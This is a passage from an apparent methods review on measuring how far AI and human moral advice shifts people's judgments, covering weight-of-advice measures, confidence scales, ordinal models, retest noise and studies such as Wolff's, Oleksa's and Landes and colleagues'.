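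Some experiments don't record a first choice. In Wolff's first study, 1,168 people made choices in nine dilemmas, and most received advice before they decided. The advice was either deontological (follow a moral rule, such as not killing) or utilitarian (choose the best overall outcome), and was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Compared with people who received no advice, those who received deontological advice had 75% higher odds of choosing the deontological option when the label was AI and 78% higher when it was human. Utilitarian advice had no detectable effect.

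Choices matched the AI's advice 55% of the time. Wolff chose the direction of the advice at random, so about half the choices would have matched it even if everybody had ignored it. Recommending an option, instead of its opposite, therefore raised the share of people who chose it by only about 10 percentage points.

The second study used 20 everyday dilemmas with 754 participants. Wolff presented the advice as the majority view in a survey, and it favored either the altruistic or the selfish option. Both kinds of advice influenced choices, and the AI label again made little overall difference.

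Wolff's fourth study comes closest to a judge-advisor experiment. Its 356 participants, mainly from the University of Regensburg, considered four dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, the standard trolley case, pulling a lever diverts a trolley from five people toward one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The other two were everyday dilemmas about helping a neighbor and giving to a homeless man. Participants chose one of two actions, then read two sentences of advice that supported or opposed their choice at random. Wolff labeled the advice as ChatGPT's or a previous participant's, and showed a portrait with the human advice. Participants then used a slider from 1 to 101 to rate how likely they were to make the same choice again. Wolff counted a rating on the unlikely side of the midpoint as a change of decision.

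When the advice opposed their first choice, participants switched in 36 of 275 cases (13.1%) with the AI label and in 49 of 294 cases (16.7%) with the human label. Wolff found no reliable difference between the labels. Switching depended much more on the dilemma and the direction of the advice.

| Dilemma | Advice to | Switched |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | Refuse to push | 10 of 31 (32.3%) |
| Footbridge | Push | 5 of 103 (4.9%) |
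| Switch | Leave the lever alone | 7 of 52 (13.5%) |
| Switch | Pull the lever | 12 of 91 (13.2%) |
| Neighbor | Act altruistically | 17 of 48 (35.4%) |
| Neighbor | Act selfishly | 11 of 97 (11.3%) |
| Homeless man | Act altruistically | 14 of 57 (24.6%) |
| Homeless man | Act selfishly | 9 of 90 (10.0%) |

Wolff attributes this pattern to social approval, arguing that people readily accept advice that agrees with common moral norms and dismiss advice to be selfish or to harm someone. That is plausible, but the two groups in each dilemma also differed in their first choices. The 31 people advised against pushing had first said they would push, while the 103 advised to push had first refused. If the 31 were less sure of their choice, equally persuasive advice would have switched a larger share of them, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't record how sure they were.

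The slider should have revealed smaller movements. Wolff reports that ratings shifted systematically toward the advice even when people kept to their choice, but the data do not support this. In the sacrificial dilemmas, where higher ratings mean more deontological answers, people who received human advice to follow the moral rule ended at 43 on average, and those who received human advice to break it ended at 78. Everyone in this analysis had received advice against their first choice, so the two groups started on opposite sides. The people who ended at 78 on average had started with the deontological option and mostly stayed there, so the gap between the groups largely reflects where they started. Some of them may well have moved toward the advice, but Wolff would have needed a slider rating before the advice as well as after it to find out.

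### Choice and confidence on one scale

Psychologists who study perception have a format that keeps the choice but also records smaller changes. Participants choose an option and say how confident they are with a single click on a line. One half of the line stands for each option, and positions further from the middle mean greater confidence. The line has a gap in the middle, so everybody has to pick a side. If answers on one side count as negative and those on the other as positive, the measure is

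influence = d × (C2 − C1)

where C1 and C2 are the signed confidence before and after the advice, and d is +1 if the advice favors the positive side and −1 if it favors the negative side. Suppose a reader says the accountant should not report her boss, with a confidence of 30 out of 50, so C1 is −30. After the chatbot argues for reporting, she still says no but with a confidence of only 12. The influence is −12 − (−30) = 18, although a yes-or-no measure would show nothing. The formula also counts increased confidence after supportive advice, so it can detect a chatbot that reinforces what people already believe.

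*Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making* (Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung, 2021) used this scale with 24 people, who decided over hundreds of trials which of two boxes contained more dots. A recorded voice sometimes named the left or the right box. When free advice contradicted their first choice, participants switched 32% of the time on average, with individual rates ranging from 0% to 72%. Otherwise they ignored the advice or kept their choice with somewhat less confidence. People who switched usually had very little confidence in their new answer.

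This last pattern makes the average influence misleading. A person who goes from 40 on one side to 3 on the other moves 43 points, while a person who starts at 5 and ends in the same place moves only 8. As a result, disagreement produced larger average shifts among people who were more confident at first. Yet the switch rate fell from 54% in the least confident quarter of the trials to 11% in the most confident quarter. The average shift alone would make confident people seem easier to influence, so a study with this scale should report the switch rate too.

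The ends of the scale cause a different problem. The scale in *General method* runs from −55 to +55, so a person who starts at 42 can gain at most 13 points from agreeing advice but can lose up to 97 from disagreeing advice. To make the two comparable, *General method* caps the measured influence of disagreeing advice at the amount the person could have gained, so a fall from 42 to 2 counts as 13 points instead of 40. This makes the comparison fairer, but it reduces the measured change most for people who abandon a view they were nearly certain of. *General method* acknowledges that these may be the most interesting changes, which is surely true in research on moral influence.

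A question about dots has a correct answer, so confidence is how likely people think they are to be right. Confidence in a moral judgment is less straightforward. A reader may be completely sure that the accountant's case is a close call, with strong reasons on both sides. On a signed scale she has to mark a position near the middle, as would a reader who has no idea what to think. A separate question about confidence would distinguish them, but it would add a second measure to analyze.

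### Ordered options

Ordered answer options are a compromise between a slider and a yes-or-no choice. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, gave 56 younger and 74 older adults the switch and footbridge dilemmas. Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate), read a ChatGPT argument against their own answer, and rated it again. About 32% reversed their judgment in the switch dilemma and 37% in the footbridge dilemma.

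These rates are more than double the average in Wolff's fourth study, but the experiments differ too much to compare directly. In Tamura's experiment, ChatGPT's arguments were written to expose problems in the participant's own judgment, and no participants rated the dilemmas twice without seeing an argument.

Tamura and colleagues also calculated how many points each person moved. Older adults moved significantly more than younger ones in the switch dilemma, but for reversals the researchers found only a tendency in that direction. The choice of measure therefore affects whether older people appear more susceptible to AI arguments. The age difference needs to be replicated because the researchers did not preregister their analysis.

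*Robots in the moral loop* (2025), published in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, applied ordered options to a harder trade-off. The researchers randomly assigned 62 US military cadets to work on simulated operations for three months with either a human assistant (21 cadets) or a humanoid robot (41 cadets). The cadets then read about a war and chose one of five ways to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. Option 1 sacrificed all the soldiers to save all the civilians, option 5 did the reverse, and the other three were compromises. The total death toll was about 6 million under options 1 and 2, about 5 million under options 3 and 4, and about 4 million under option 5.

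Each cadet answered three times. After the first answer, the assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, which pointed to option 5. After the second answer, the same assistant recommended minimizing civilian deaths, which pointed to option 1. The median answer went from 2 to 3 and back to 2.

Thirty cadets, or 48%, changed their answer after the first recommendation, and the rates were almost the same for the robot (20 of 41) and the human (10 of 21). With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be 25 percentage points in either direction. The 48% is not a switch rate, because it includes cadets who moved only one step and its denominator includes any who had already chosen option 5 and could not move toward the advice.

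Of the 30 who changed, 28 (93%) changed again after the second recommendation, and 16 (53%) ended at their original answer. The paper describes the other 14 as having made a lasting change, which is easy to misread as a lasting effect of the first recommendation. Only one cadet in the whole study finished closer to option 5 than he or she had started, so at least 13 of the 14 had moved past their original answer toward option 1, the direction of the second recommendation.

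Every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order, so their return toward their original choice is hard to interpret. The argument for protecting civilians may have persuaded them, but they may also have lost faith in an assistant that had just contradicted itself, or regretted their second answer. Some explained their final choice by saying it was their original one. The typical cadet had started at option 2, so the second recommendation was to move back toward their original view. If half the cadets had received the recommendations in the opposite order, the researchers could have separated the effect of the argument from the effect of its coming last.

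The study also had no control arm. Some cadets might have changed their answers just because they were asked the same question three times, and others because being asked again right after a recommendation suggested that they should give a new answer. Random assignment to a robot or a human can't reveal this, because both groups received advice. A control conversation is not difficult to add. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgments and four with a chatbot that was not. Their ratings changed only after the persuasive conversations.

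### Are the steps on a moral scale equal?

The weight of advice is a ratio of distances, so it makes sense only if a step means the same everywhere on the scale. This is true of kilometers but not of the cadets' options. A cadet who moves from option 2 to option 3 after the first recommendation has covered a third of the distance to option 5. But the recommendation was about total deaths, and on that scale the same cadet has covered half the distance, from 6 million to 5 million with the advice at 4 million. A cadet who moves from option 3 to option 4 has covered half the remaining distance in options, but the total number of deaths is unchanged.

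Tamura's scale has a similar problem. A step from 3 to 4 turns "inappropriate" into "appropriate," while a step from 5 to 6 only makes an existing view firmer. Tamura and colleagues counted each step as one point in their averages. Even on a slider with 101 positions, equal distances may not represent equal changes in judgment. People may treat the middle as a boundary they are reluctant to cross, or reserve the ends for views they would never give up.

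Researchers can avoid the assumption by using only the order of the answers. The simplest way is to count how many people moved in each direction. Between their first and last answers, 19 cadets moved toward protecting civilians and one moved the other way. If both directions had been equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 25,000 studies. *Robots in the moral loop* uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is common for ordered data, but that test ranks changes by size, so it still treats a two-step change as larger than a one-step change.

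An ordinal model goes further and estimates how far apart the answers are. The usual version, the cumulative logit model, assumes that each person has a hidden position on the question and that thresholds divide the range of positions into the available answers:

P(answer is k or lower) = 1 / (1 + exp(m − c_k))

Here m is the typical position in the group and c_k is the threshold between answer k and the next one. The thresholds can be any distance apart. Suppose a five-option scale has thresholds at −1, 0.4, 1.4 and 2.2, and m is 0 before the advice. Then 27% of people choose option 1 and 10% choose option 5. If the advice raises m by 1, these shares become 12% and 23%. The change in m is the model's estimate of how much the advice moved the group. Since each participant answers more than once, the model also needs a term for how high or low that person's answers usually are.

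The basic model assumes that advice moves people equally far wherever they start, although analysts can relax this. A bigger drawback is that the change in m doesn't show what share of the distance to the advice people moved. To turn it into a weight of advice, the researcher would have to put the chatbot's recommendation on the hidden scale, which brings back the problem of where to place it.

Treating slider points as equal is reasonable when researchers randomly assign readers to an AI or a human advisor, because the two groups start from similar positions and any unevenness in the slider affects both in much the same way. It is riskier when they compare people who start in different places. Suppose one reader moves from 50 to 60 and another from 85 to 93. The first moved further in points. But if the ratings are probabilities and the analyst converts them to log-odds, a scale on which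 changes near certainty count for more, the second moved further (0.85 versus 0.41). Researchers cannot tell from the ratings alone which reader changed her mind more.

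## How far have people moved toward moral advice?

### Majorities as advisors

Other people's opinions can change moral judgments, but perhaps more easily in one direction than the other. In *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, Bostyn and Roets (2017) asked people to choose between two answers to trolley-type dilemmas: a deontological one that respects the rule against killing, and a consequentialist one that saves more people. Some participants also saw invented figures showing that most earlier participants had favored one of the answers. Participants conformed more to a deontological majority than to a consequentialist one.

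Bostyn and Roets thought people were strategically shifting from consequentialist answers to deontological ones, but they asked for only one judgment per dilemma, so they couldn't observe anyone shifting. A plausible motive for shifting is to look warmer and more moral, which is why people gave non-utilitarian answers in research cited by Myers and Everett (2025) in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*.

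In *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, Hennig and Rebholz (2022) added a first judgment so that they could observe the shift. They gave British adults the same ten dilemmas and randomly assigned them to see a deontological majority, a consequentialist majority or no information. Among the 242 people who answered only once, the deontological majority reduced consequentialist answers and the consequentialist majority had no effect, as in the original study. Another 483 people answered before and after seeing the figures. In this group, both majorities influenced the final answers and the asymmetry disappeared. They found only weak evidence of the shift that Bostyn and Roets had proposed.

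Asking people for an answer before the advice may have made a real effect easier to detect, because people disagree a lot about these dilemmas and knowing where each person started removes much of that variation from the comparison. Answering first may also have changed how people responded, for example by making the figures look like a reason to reconsider. Either way, a study that asks only after the advice could make one kind of moral advice look ineffective when it isn't. This might have happened in Wolff's first study, in which utilitarian advice had no detectable effect on choices.

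These results are preliminary, since they come from a summary for a conference talk that Hennig and Rebholz then withdrew. *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research* (Hennig, Rebholz and Hütter, 2023) preregisters a follow-up in which 389 people would each see all three kinds of information across the ten dilemmas, but it contains no results. Both experiments ask people to choose between two answers, so they can produce only switch rates.

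### A chatbot with its recommendation on the slider

*Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, comes much closer to a standard judge-advisor experiment. Oleksa gave 108 people four moral dilemmas, each with a slider from 0 to 100. One was a fuller version of the accountant's case, in which the boss is also her mentor and helped her get the job. In the others, participants divided an inheritance between a son who had been a full-time carer and a daughter who had lived abroad, decided whether to tell a friend about a partner's suspected infidelity just before the wedding, and chose which of two patients should get the last intensive care bed.

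After the first judgment, participants rated their confidence and entered a chat with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The chatbot opened by recommending a number and argued for it. Participants could reply as often as they liked before moving the slider again. The recommended number was 15 or 20 points from the participant's own answer, give or take 3 points, unless the scale didn't extend that far. A participant who put the accountant at 40 was advised to choose about 60, and one who put her at 10 was advised to choose about 30.

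This keeps the advice distance nearly constant, which avoids several of the problems with the ratio. It also makes the advice somewhat odd, because the participant who started at 10 received arguments for reporting the boss along with a number that still leaned toward staying silent. Since the chatbot never disagreed by more than about 23 points, the experiment can't show how people respond when an AI flatly contradicts them.

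The mean weight of advice was about 0.20, so participants moved an average of 3 or 4 points toward a recommendation 15 or 20 points away. Based on the spread between participants, the 95% interval for the mean is roughly 0.14 to 0.26. Most people hardly moved, with weights near 0, while a much smaller group had weights near 1, meaning they adopted the chatbot's number or came close to it.

Oleksa mainly asked whether the chatbot's tone matters. Participants met a neutral chatbot that wrote impersonally, a warm one that addressed them kindly as "you," or one that presented the dilemma as a problem "we" were working through together.

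| Dilemma | Chatbot argued for | Trials lost | Neutral | Warm | Shared problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | Reporting the boss | 33 of 108 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Inheritance | A more even split | 0 of 108 | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Wedding | Staying silent | 13 of 108 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Intensive care bed | The older patient, who had better odds | 1 of 108 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
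| Mean across participants | | 47 of 432 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

The three means did not differ significantly (p = 0.25). That is weak evidence that tone makes no difference, because each group had only 34 to 37 people. The true difference between the warm and neutral chatbots could plausibly be as large as 0.2, enough to double the neutral chatbot's weight. Participants also did not notice the tones, rating the warm chatbot 4.0 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.4, even though the wording differed. The warm chatbot kept people talking longer, with a median of three turns against one for each of the others, but people who talked longer did not move further.

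The 47 trials were lost because the advice equaled the participant's first answer, which left the weight undefined. This happened when the participant had already chosen the end of the scale that the chatbot was arguing for. In the accountant's case, 33 people had put the slider at 100, so the chatbot could not recommend anything higher. This was hard to foresee from the pilot, whose 32 participants averaged 40 on the same question. The lost trials therefore come from the people who already agreed most strongly with the chatbot, and nearly all of these trials involve two dilemmas.

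Losing these people is less of a problem than keeping those whose first ratings were just short of the end of the scale. The gap between their ratings and the advice is so small that their weights are unreliable. Oleksa excluded only gaps of exactly zero, so these small gaps stayed in. They were probably most common in the accountant's case, where weights varied the most. Nearly all of the warm chatbot's advantage over the neutral one also comes from this dilemma, which makes that advantage even less convincing.

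How far people moved toward the advice varied more between dilemmas than between tones. On the inheritance, they did not move toward the chatbot's advice at all. Oleksa's explanation is that the advice contradicted a near-consensus, since everyone in the pilot had given the carer at least half. But pilot participants had also mostly agreed about the intensive care bed, and people still moved about a quarter of the way toward the less popular choice in that dilemma. The chatbot may have had a better argument in the medical case, where it could cite a 65% chance of survival against 45%. With only one dilemma of each kind, we can't tell whether this explains the difference.

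After seeing the main results, Oleksa also tested many possible influences on the weight. Among people with below-median confidence, the mean weight was 0.28 with the warm chatbot and 0.11 with the neutral one (p = 0.03). If the difference is real, a warm tone has more effect on less confident people. But this was one of about sixteen such comparisons, and Oleksa acknowledges that it would not remain significant after correcting for their number. Neither confidence alone nor scores on a questionnaire about how easily people are persuaded predicted the weight. People who thought they knew more about AI moved somewhat less toward the advice.

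Oleksa's mean of 0.20 is lower than the typical mean of 0.3 that *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports for judge-advisor studies, and lower than the pooled average of 0.39 in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis. But many of those studies raised their averages by setting negative weights to 0, while Oleksa kept them. The gap between the advice and people's own answers was also much smaller than the gap of about 47 points at which the weight peaked in Schreiner and colleagues' slider study.

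The 0.20 figure is a rough first estimate. It comes from one student project that had no control arm and recruited well-educated volunteers through campus posters and word of mouth.

### Resistance to a stubborn chatbot

Before the main experiment, Oleksa tried a version in which the chatbot never changed its number, whatever the participant said. Twelve people completed it. In about 27% of the 45 usable trials, participants moved their answers away from the advice. One wrote, "If you're being stubborn, then I'll be stubborn too." Another complained that the chatbot pretended to be agreeable but left the participant to do all the moving.

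Oleksa attributes this to reactance, people's tendency to resist when someone seems to restrict their freedom to choose. The instructions had described the chat as collaboration, which probably made the chatbot's unchanging position more annoying. If reactance is common with moral advice, a more forceful chatbot could end up with less influence, and truncating negative weights would hide the reason.

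The pilot can't establish this, because it had no flexible chatbot for comparison. Twenty-seven percent is only about 12 trials, and participants may have moved the slider by accident in some of them. The comments are stronger evidence than the percentage, because several participants gave the same explanation without being prompted.

Oleksa first tried a chatbot that conceded a fixed amount on a follow-up turn, but rejected it because it seemed to have no position. In the final version, the chatbot could move up to 5 points toward the participant, once per dilemma, and only in response to a new consideration. This is more like a real conversation, but it makes the weight harder to interpret. Suppose the chatbot recommends 80 to someone at 60, concedes 5 points, and the two settle on 75. They agree completely, yet the weight is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75 rather than 1, because the formula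 still uses the original recommendation. Oleksa did not record the chatbot's position on each turn, so nobody can correct for this or check that the chatbot followed the rule.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026, *Cognition*) reports three studies with much larger samples, using everyday dilemmas between helping oneself and helping others. In one dilemma, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, and then find you could get $300 online. Participants answered on a slider from −50 (the egoistic option) to 50 (the altruistic option).

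In Study 1, 189 people in the UK judged six dilemmas, each after reading four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher named Frederick Shields, and each person read only egoistic or only altruistic advice. People who read egoistic advice gave more egoistic answers than those who read altruistic advice, by 13 points with one label and 15 with the other, and the difference between labels was well within chance. The answers differed in this way even though participants rated the quality of the egoistic advice at 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice.

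Participants in Study 1 gave only one judgment per dilemma. In Study 2, 490 people judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, both before and after receiving advice. Between the two judgments, they asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions. It gave half the participants useful answers and the rest useless ones. For example, when one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, AdviceAI suggested daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plants. Everyone then received sensible, prewritten advice about the dilemma they had judged, presented as AdviceAI's.

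Landes and colleagues report an average absolute change of 18.5 points, the midpoint of the averages for egoistic advice (22.2 points) and altruistic advice (14.8 points). Absolute change counts a move of 10 points away from the advice the same as a move of 10 points toward it. The paper's regression results show the signed movement instead.

| Advice | AdviceAI had been useful | AdviceAI had been useless |
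|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 6.2 points toward the advice | 11.5 points toward the advice |
| Egoistic | 17.6 points toward the advice | 17.6 points toward the advice |

These average 13.2 points, which is the shift that matters for influence. The two averages also show how much people moved the wrong way:

average movement toward the advice + average movement away from it = 18.5

average movement toward the advice − average movement away from it = 13.2

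So movement toward the advice averaged about 15.9 points per person and movement away from it about 2.6. Some of each is probably noise.

Even 13.2 points is probably more than the same advice would move answers on a typical everyday dilemma. When the researchers analyzed Study 1's AI-labeled advice separately for each dilemma, they found a significant effect in only three of the six. For Study 2, they kept the two with the clearest effects, because the third would have required too many participants. This is sensible for testing what makes advice work, but it inflates any estimate of how well advice works in general. Opposite advice pushed people's answers about 26 points apart in Study 2, roughly twice the gap in Study 1.

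Egoistic advice produced the larger shift (17.6 points, compared with 8.8 for altruistic advice), and Landes and colleagues describe its effect as stronger. But altruistic advice may have had more influence relative to how far judgments could move. In Study 3, which used the same dilemmas, people began at about 25 on average, 75 points from the egoistic end of the scale and 25 from the altruistic end. If participants in Study 2 began in the same place, egoistic advice moved them 17.6 / 75 = 23% of the way to its end, and altruistic advice moved them 8.8 / 25 = 35% of the way.

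People moved at least as far toward advice from the chatbot that had given useless answers as toward advice from the one that had given useful ones. Landes and colleagues conclude that an AI's past performance doesn't affect how persuasive its moral advice is. But the bad chatbot's sensible advice on the test dilemma raised people's rating of its quality from −33 to about 1, on a scale from −50 to 50. That one good answer may have been enough to make up for the earlier useless ones.

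Study 3 tested for moral deference, adopting a moral view because the advisor holds it rather than because one has judged the reasons. All 663 participants received a recommendation to take the egoistic option. One group received it with the same good reasons as before. A second group read it followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The third group read absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

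| Reasons given | Average movement |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | About 10 points toward the advice |
| No reasons | 7 points toward the advice |
| Absurd reasons | 7 points away from the advice |

The difference between good reasons and no reasons was not significant. Landes and colleagues infer that people were deferring. On their account, people check the advice for obvious faults and, if they find none, move toward it because the AI recommended it. They cite a similar result by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, who found that adding a justification to ChatGPT's advice on a sacrificial dilemma made it no more persuasive.

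The absurd reasons clearly mattered, but the researchers had not predicted that people would move away from the advice, and they recommend caution about that result. The evidence for deference is weaker, because the 95% interval for the extra effect of good reasons, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about −1 to 7 points. Good reasons could therefore have doubled the effect of the bare recommendation without the study reliably detecting it.

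The people who received advice without reasons could also easily think of a reason themselves. Anyone who reads that the laptop would sell for $300 online instead of $200 knows why someone might recommend selling it online. The recommendation could prompt people to take that reason more seriously, which would not be blind deference. A better test would use a dilemma in which the best argument is hard to think of, so that only the people shown the argument would know it.

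People moved about 10 points in Study 3, compared with 17.6 in Study 2, although the dilemmas and the egoistic advice with good reasons were the same. Different samples of British adults can evidently move by quite different amounts even when the materials are the same.

### People distrust AI moral advisors but still move

People say they don't want moral advice from AI. Across four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett found that people trusted AI moral advisors less than human ones. They trusted both kinds of advisor less when the advice was utilitarian, and they expected AI to be more utilitarian than humans. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than they would with a human.

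This distrust doesn't seem to reduce movement much once people have read the advice. In Landes and colleagues' first study, participants rated the philosopher's advice as more reliable than ChatGPT's (58 against 51 out of 100), but both moved their judgments about equally. Tamura and colleagues found that neither general trust in AI nor previous experience with chatbots predicted who reversed their judgment after reading ChatGPT's counterarguments.

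People who were less confident in their first answer were more likely to reverse it, but Oleksa found no link between confidence and the weight of advice. The different measures may explain this. People who are unsure probably start closer to the middle of the scale, where a small movement is enough to count as a reversal. Crossing the middle has no special effect on the weight of advice.

People may distrust AI moral advice and still be moved by it because studies of trust and studies of influence measure different decisions. A trust rating may predict whether someone would go to an AI for advice, but in an experiment everyone gets the advice, including people who would never have asked for it. Distrust could therefore limit AI's moral influence by keeping people away, without protecting those who read the advice anyway. Distrust may also fade with exposure. ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish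 human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026), which reposts an article from the Wharton business school, describes an aversion to AI's guidance that shrinks as people see more of it.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied which AI advisors people would choose to consult. They built three advisors for each of 121 participants, based on the participant's answers to a questionnaire about values. One advisor matched those values in both its decision and its reasons, one only in its decision, and one only in its reasons. Across eight everyday dilemmas, participants most often wanted to consult the advisor that matched only in its reasons (40% of choices). For new tasks, participants refused all three advisors in 12% of cases if the AI would only be consulted, and in 38% if it would act for them.

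Park and colleagues inferred the favored decision from the questionnaire instead of asking participants what they would do, so some of the "opposite" recommendations may have been what participants already wanted. Still, the result suggests that people don't choose an AI only because its recommendation fits their values. If they choose advisors who argue from those values, advice they seek out could move them further than advice that experimenters assign, and none of the weights measured so far would show this.

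People are also bad at telling whether advice has moved them. In Landes and colleagues' third study, participants largely said they would have given the same answer whatever AdviceAI recommended. They said so equally in all three groups, although two groups had moved toward the advice on average and one had moved away. Asking users whether a chatbot has influenced their moral views therefore cannot replace recording those views before and after the advice.

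### Which results can be compared?

Oleksa's 0.20 is a true weight of advice, because the chatbot's recommendation was a number on the participant's own scale. In Landes and colleagues' studies, the advice recommended an option but didn't include a number. The group averages from those studies still give approximate weights if the two options are treated as the ends of the slider. For Studies 1 and 2, the weight is the gap between the average answers of people who received opposite advice, divided by the 100 points between the options. For Study 3, it is the average movement divided by the 75 points between the average first answer and the egoistic end.

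| Experiment | Calculation | Approximate weight |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, six dilemmas | 13 to 15 / 100 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
| Study 2, two selected dilemmas | 26 / 100 | 0.26 |
| Study 3, good reasons | 10 / 75 | 0.13 |
| Study 3, no reasons | 7 / 75 | 0.09 |

These weights are below the 0.39 average for advice in general, but they are the lowest that the data allow. Placing the advice at −25 and 25 instead would double the weights for Studies 1 and 2 and raise the weight for good reasons in Study 3 to 0.20. Comparisons within the table are safer than comparisons with other research, because the same choice of placement affects every row.

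Some large effects can't be converted into weights. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued from either deontological or utilitarian principles. They combined each person's answers into separate scores for deontological and utilitarian inclinations. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score, each in the direction of the chatbot's principles. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large. But the chatbot argued for a whole moral theory, which has no position on the scale of inclinations, so there is no advice distance to divide by. The size of the effect in standard deviations also depends on how much people differ, since a standard deviation covers fewer points in a group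 that mostly agrees.

Tamura and colleagues' reversal rates and the cadets' rate of changed answers can't be compared with a mean weight either, because both depend heavily on people's initial answers.

Professionals in courts and hospitals make decisions with serious moral consequences, but much of the research on AI in these settings concerns predictions, such as a patient's chance of survival. Someone who revises a prediction may be correcting a factual belief while keeping the same view of who deserves treatment. Oleksa's intensive care dilemma does give a weight for advice on allocating scarce treatment, averaging about 0.28 across the three tones.

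Court studies often also use other measures. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which algorithmic advice led participants to change their predictions about defendants in 7% of cases. In another study, judges followed the recommendations of a risk assessment tool 70% of the time. The 7% counts only changed answers, while the 70% includes decisions the judges would have made anyway, so the two figures don't show whether judges are easier to influence than the participants in the experiment.

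## How much of the movement did the advice cause?

The reader who moved her slider from 60 to 65 might have done so without the chatbot. She may have put the slider back carelessly, thought of something new during the conversation, or guessed that the researchers wanted a change. The weight of advice counts all five points as influence. To find out how many of those points the advice caused, researchers have to compare her with similar people who didn't receive it.

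### How noise turns into a weight

People change their answers to moral questions even without advice. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint, from favoring the sacrifice to opposing it or the reverse. People switched about as often (13.1%) in Wolff's fourth study after an AI advised against their first choice. Wolff's participants answered twice within minutes, so fewer of them would have switched without advice, but the number is unknown.

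Choices between two options are unstable too, at least in hard cases. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked 52 people in up to ten sessions which of two patients should get a kidney. People departed from their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time when opinion was divided, but 1% of the time or less when nearly everyone preferred the same patient. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, put similar questions to 404 people and found average rates between 6% and 20%. Researchers who study moral advice usually choose divisive dilemmas, where this retest noise is greatest.

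Noise may seem harmless, since people should drift up as often as down. But it can produce a positive weight by itself, because the error in the first answer affects both the movement and the advice distance. Let T be a person's stable opinion, and let e1 and e2 be independent errors in the two answers. If the advice influences nobody, then

I = T + e1

F = T + e2

F − I = e2 − e1

A − I = A − T − e1

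When the first answer happens to be too high, e1 is positive and lowers both F − I and A − I. The two quantities therefore rise and fall together. If everyone receives the same advice, a regression of F − I on A − I has an expected slope of

slope = variance of the noise / (variance of opinions + variance of the noise)

If stable opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the slope is 100 / (400 + 100) = 0.20. People who ignored the advice would then appear to have moved a fifth of the way toward it.

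Suppose the average opinion is 50 and a reader first answers 90. An answer that high probably includes some upward error. People who answer 90 have a stable opinion of 82 on average, so her expected second answer is 82 even if the advice has no effect. Statisticians call this shift regression to the mean. If the chatbot recommended 50, she would seem to have moved 8 of the 40 points toward the advice.

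The size of the bias depends on the analysis. The 0.20 figure comes from a regression whose intercept allows for a general drift. The basic mixed-effects regression has no intercept. Its false weight would be 0.20 if the advice equaled the average opinion, but only 0.07 if the advice were 30 points away.

The false slope also equals 1 minus the correlation between people's first and second answers, if answers are equally spread out both times. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found an average correlation of 0.66, which implies a false weight of 0.34. That is close to the average weight of 0.39 for advice in general. A typical judge-advisor experiment should have much less noise, because it lasts minutes instead of a week and judges can often see their first answer. Still, a moral study that gives everyone the same advice could find a substantial weight even if the advice had no influence.

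### Fixed distances and opposing arguments

This bias disappears if the experimenter always places the advice at the same distance and in the same direction from the person's first answer. If A = I + 20, the advice distance is 20 for everyone, whatever the error in the first answer. Accidental movements up and down then cancel, and the average weight is 0 when nobody is influenced. In the experiment in *Can you trust this source?*, a computer calculated the advice from each participant's first answers, which included ratings from 0 to 100 of how hostile a person in a photograph looked. Participants thought the advice came from people in an earlier study.

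The bias returns if the chatbot always argues against the person's side. Suppose it recommends 20 points less to everyone above 50 and 20 points more to everyone below. People who first answer above 50 are more likely to have erred upward, so their second answers will be lower on average, as the chatbot recommended. With the standard deviations above and an average opinion of 50, people would move 3.6 points toward advice they ignored, giving a false weight of 0.18.

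Tamura and colleagues used opposing arguments of this kind and found reversal rates of 32% and 37%. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a rate of 14% without advice, so noise is unlikely to explain all of the reversals. Oleksa's chatbot mostly avoids the problem because it argued for the same side of each dilemma with everyone. The exception is people who started just below the end of the scale that the chatbot favored. Their first ratings were probably a little higher than their usual view, so noise would tend to move their second ratings away from the advice and lower the average weight.

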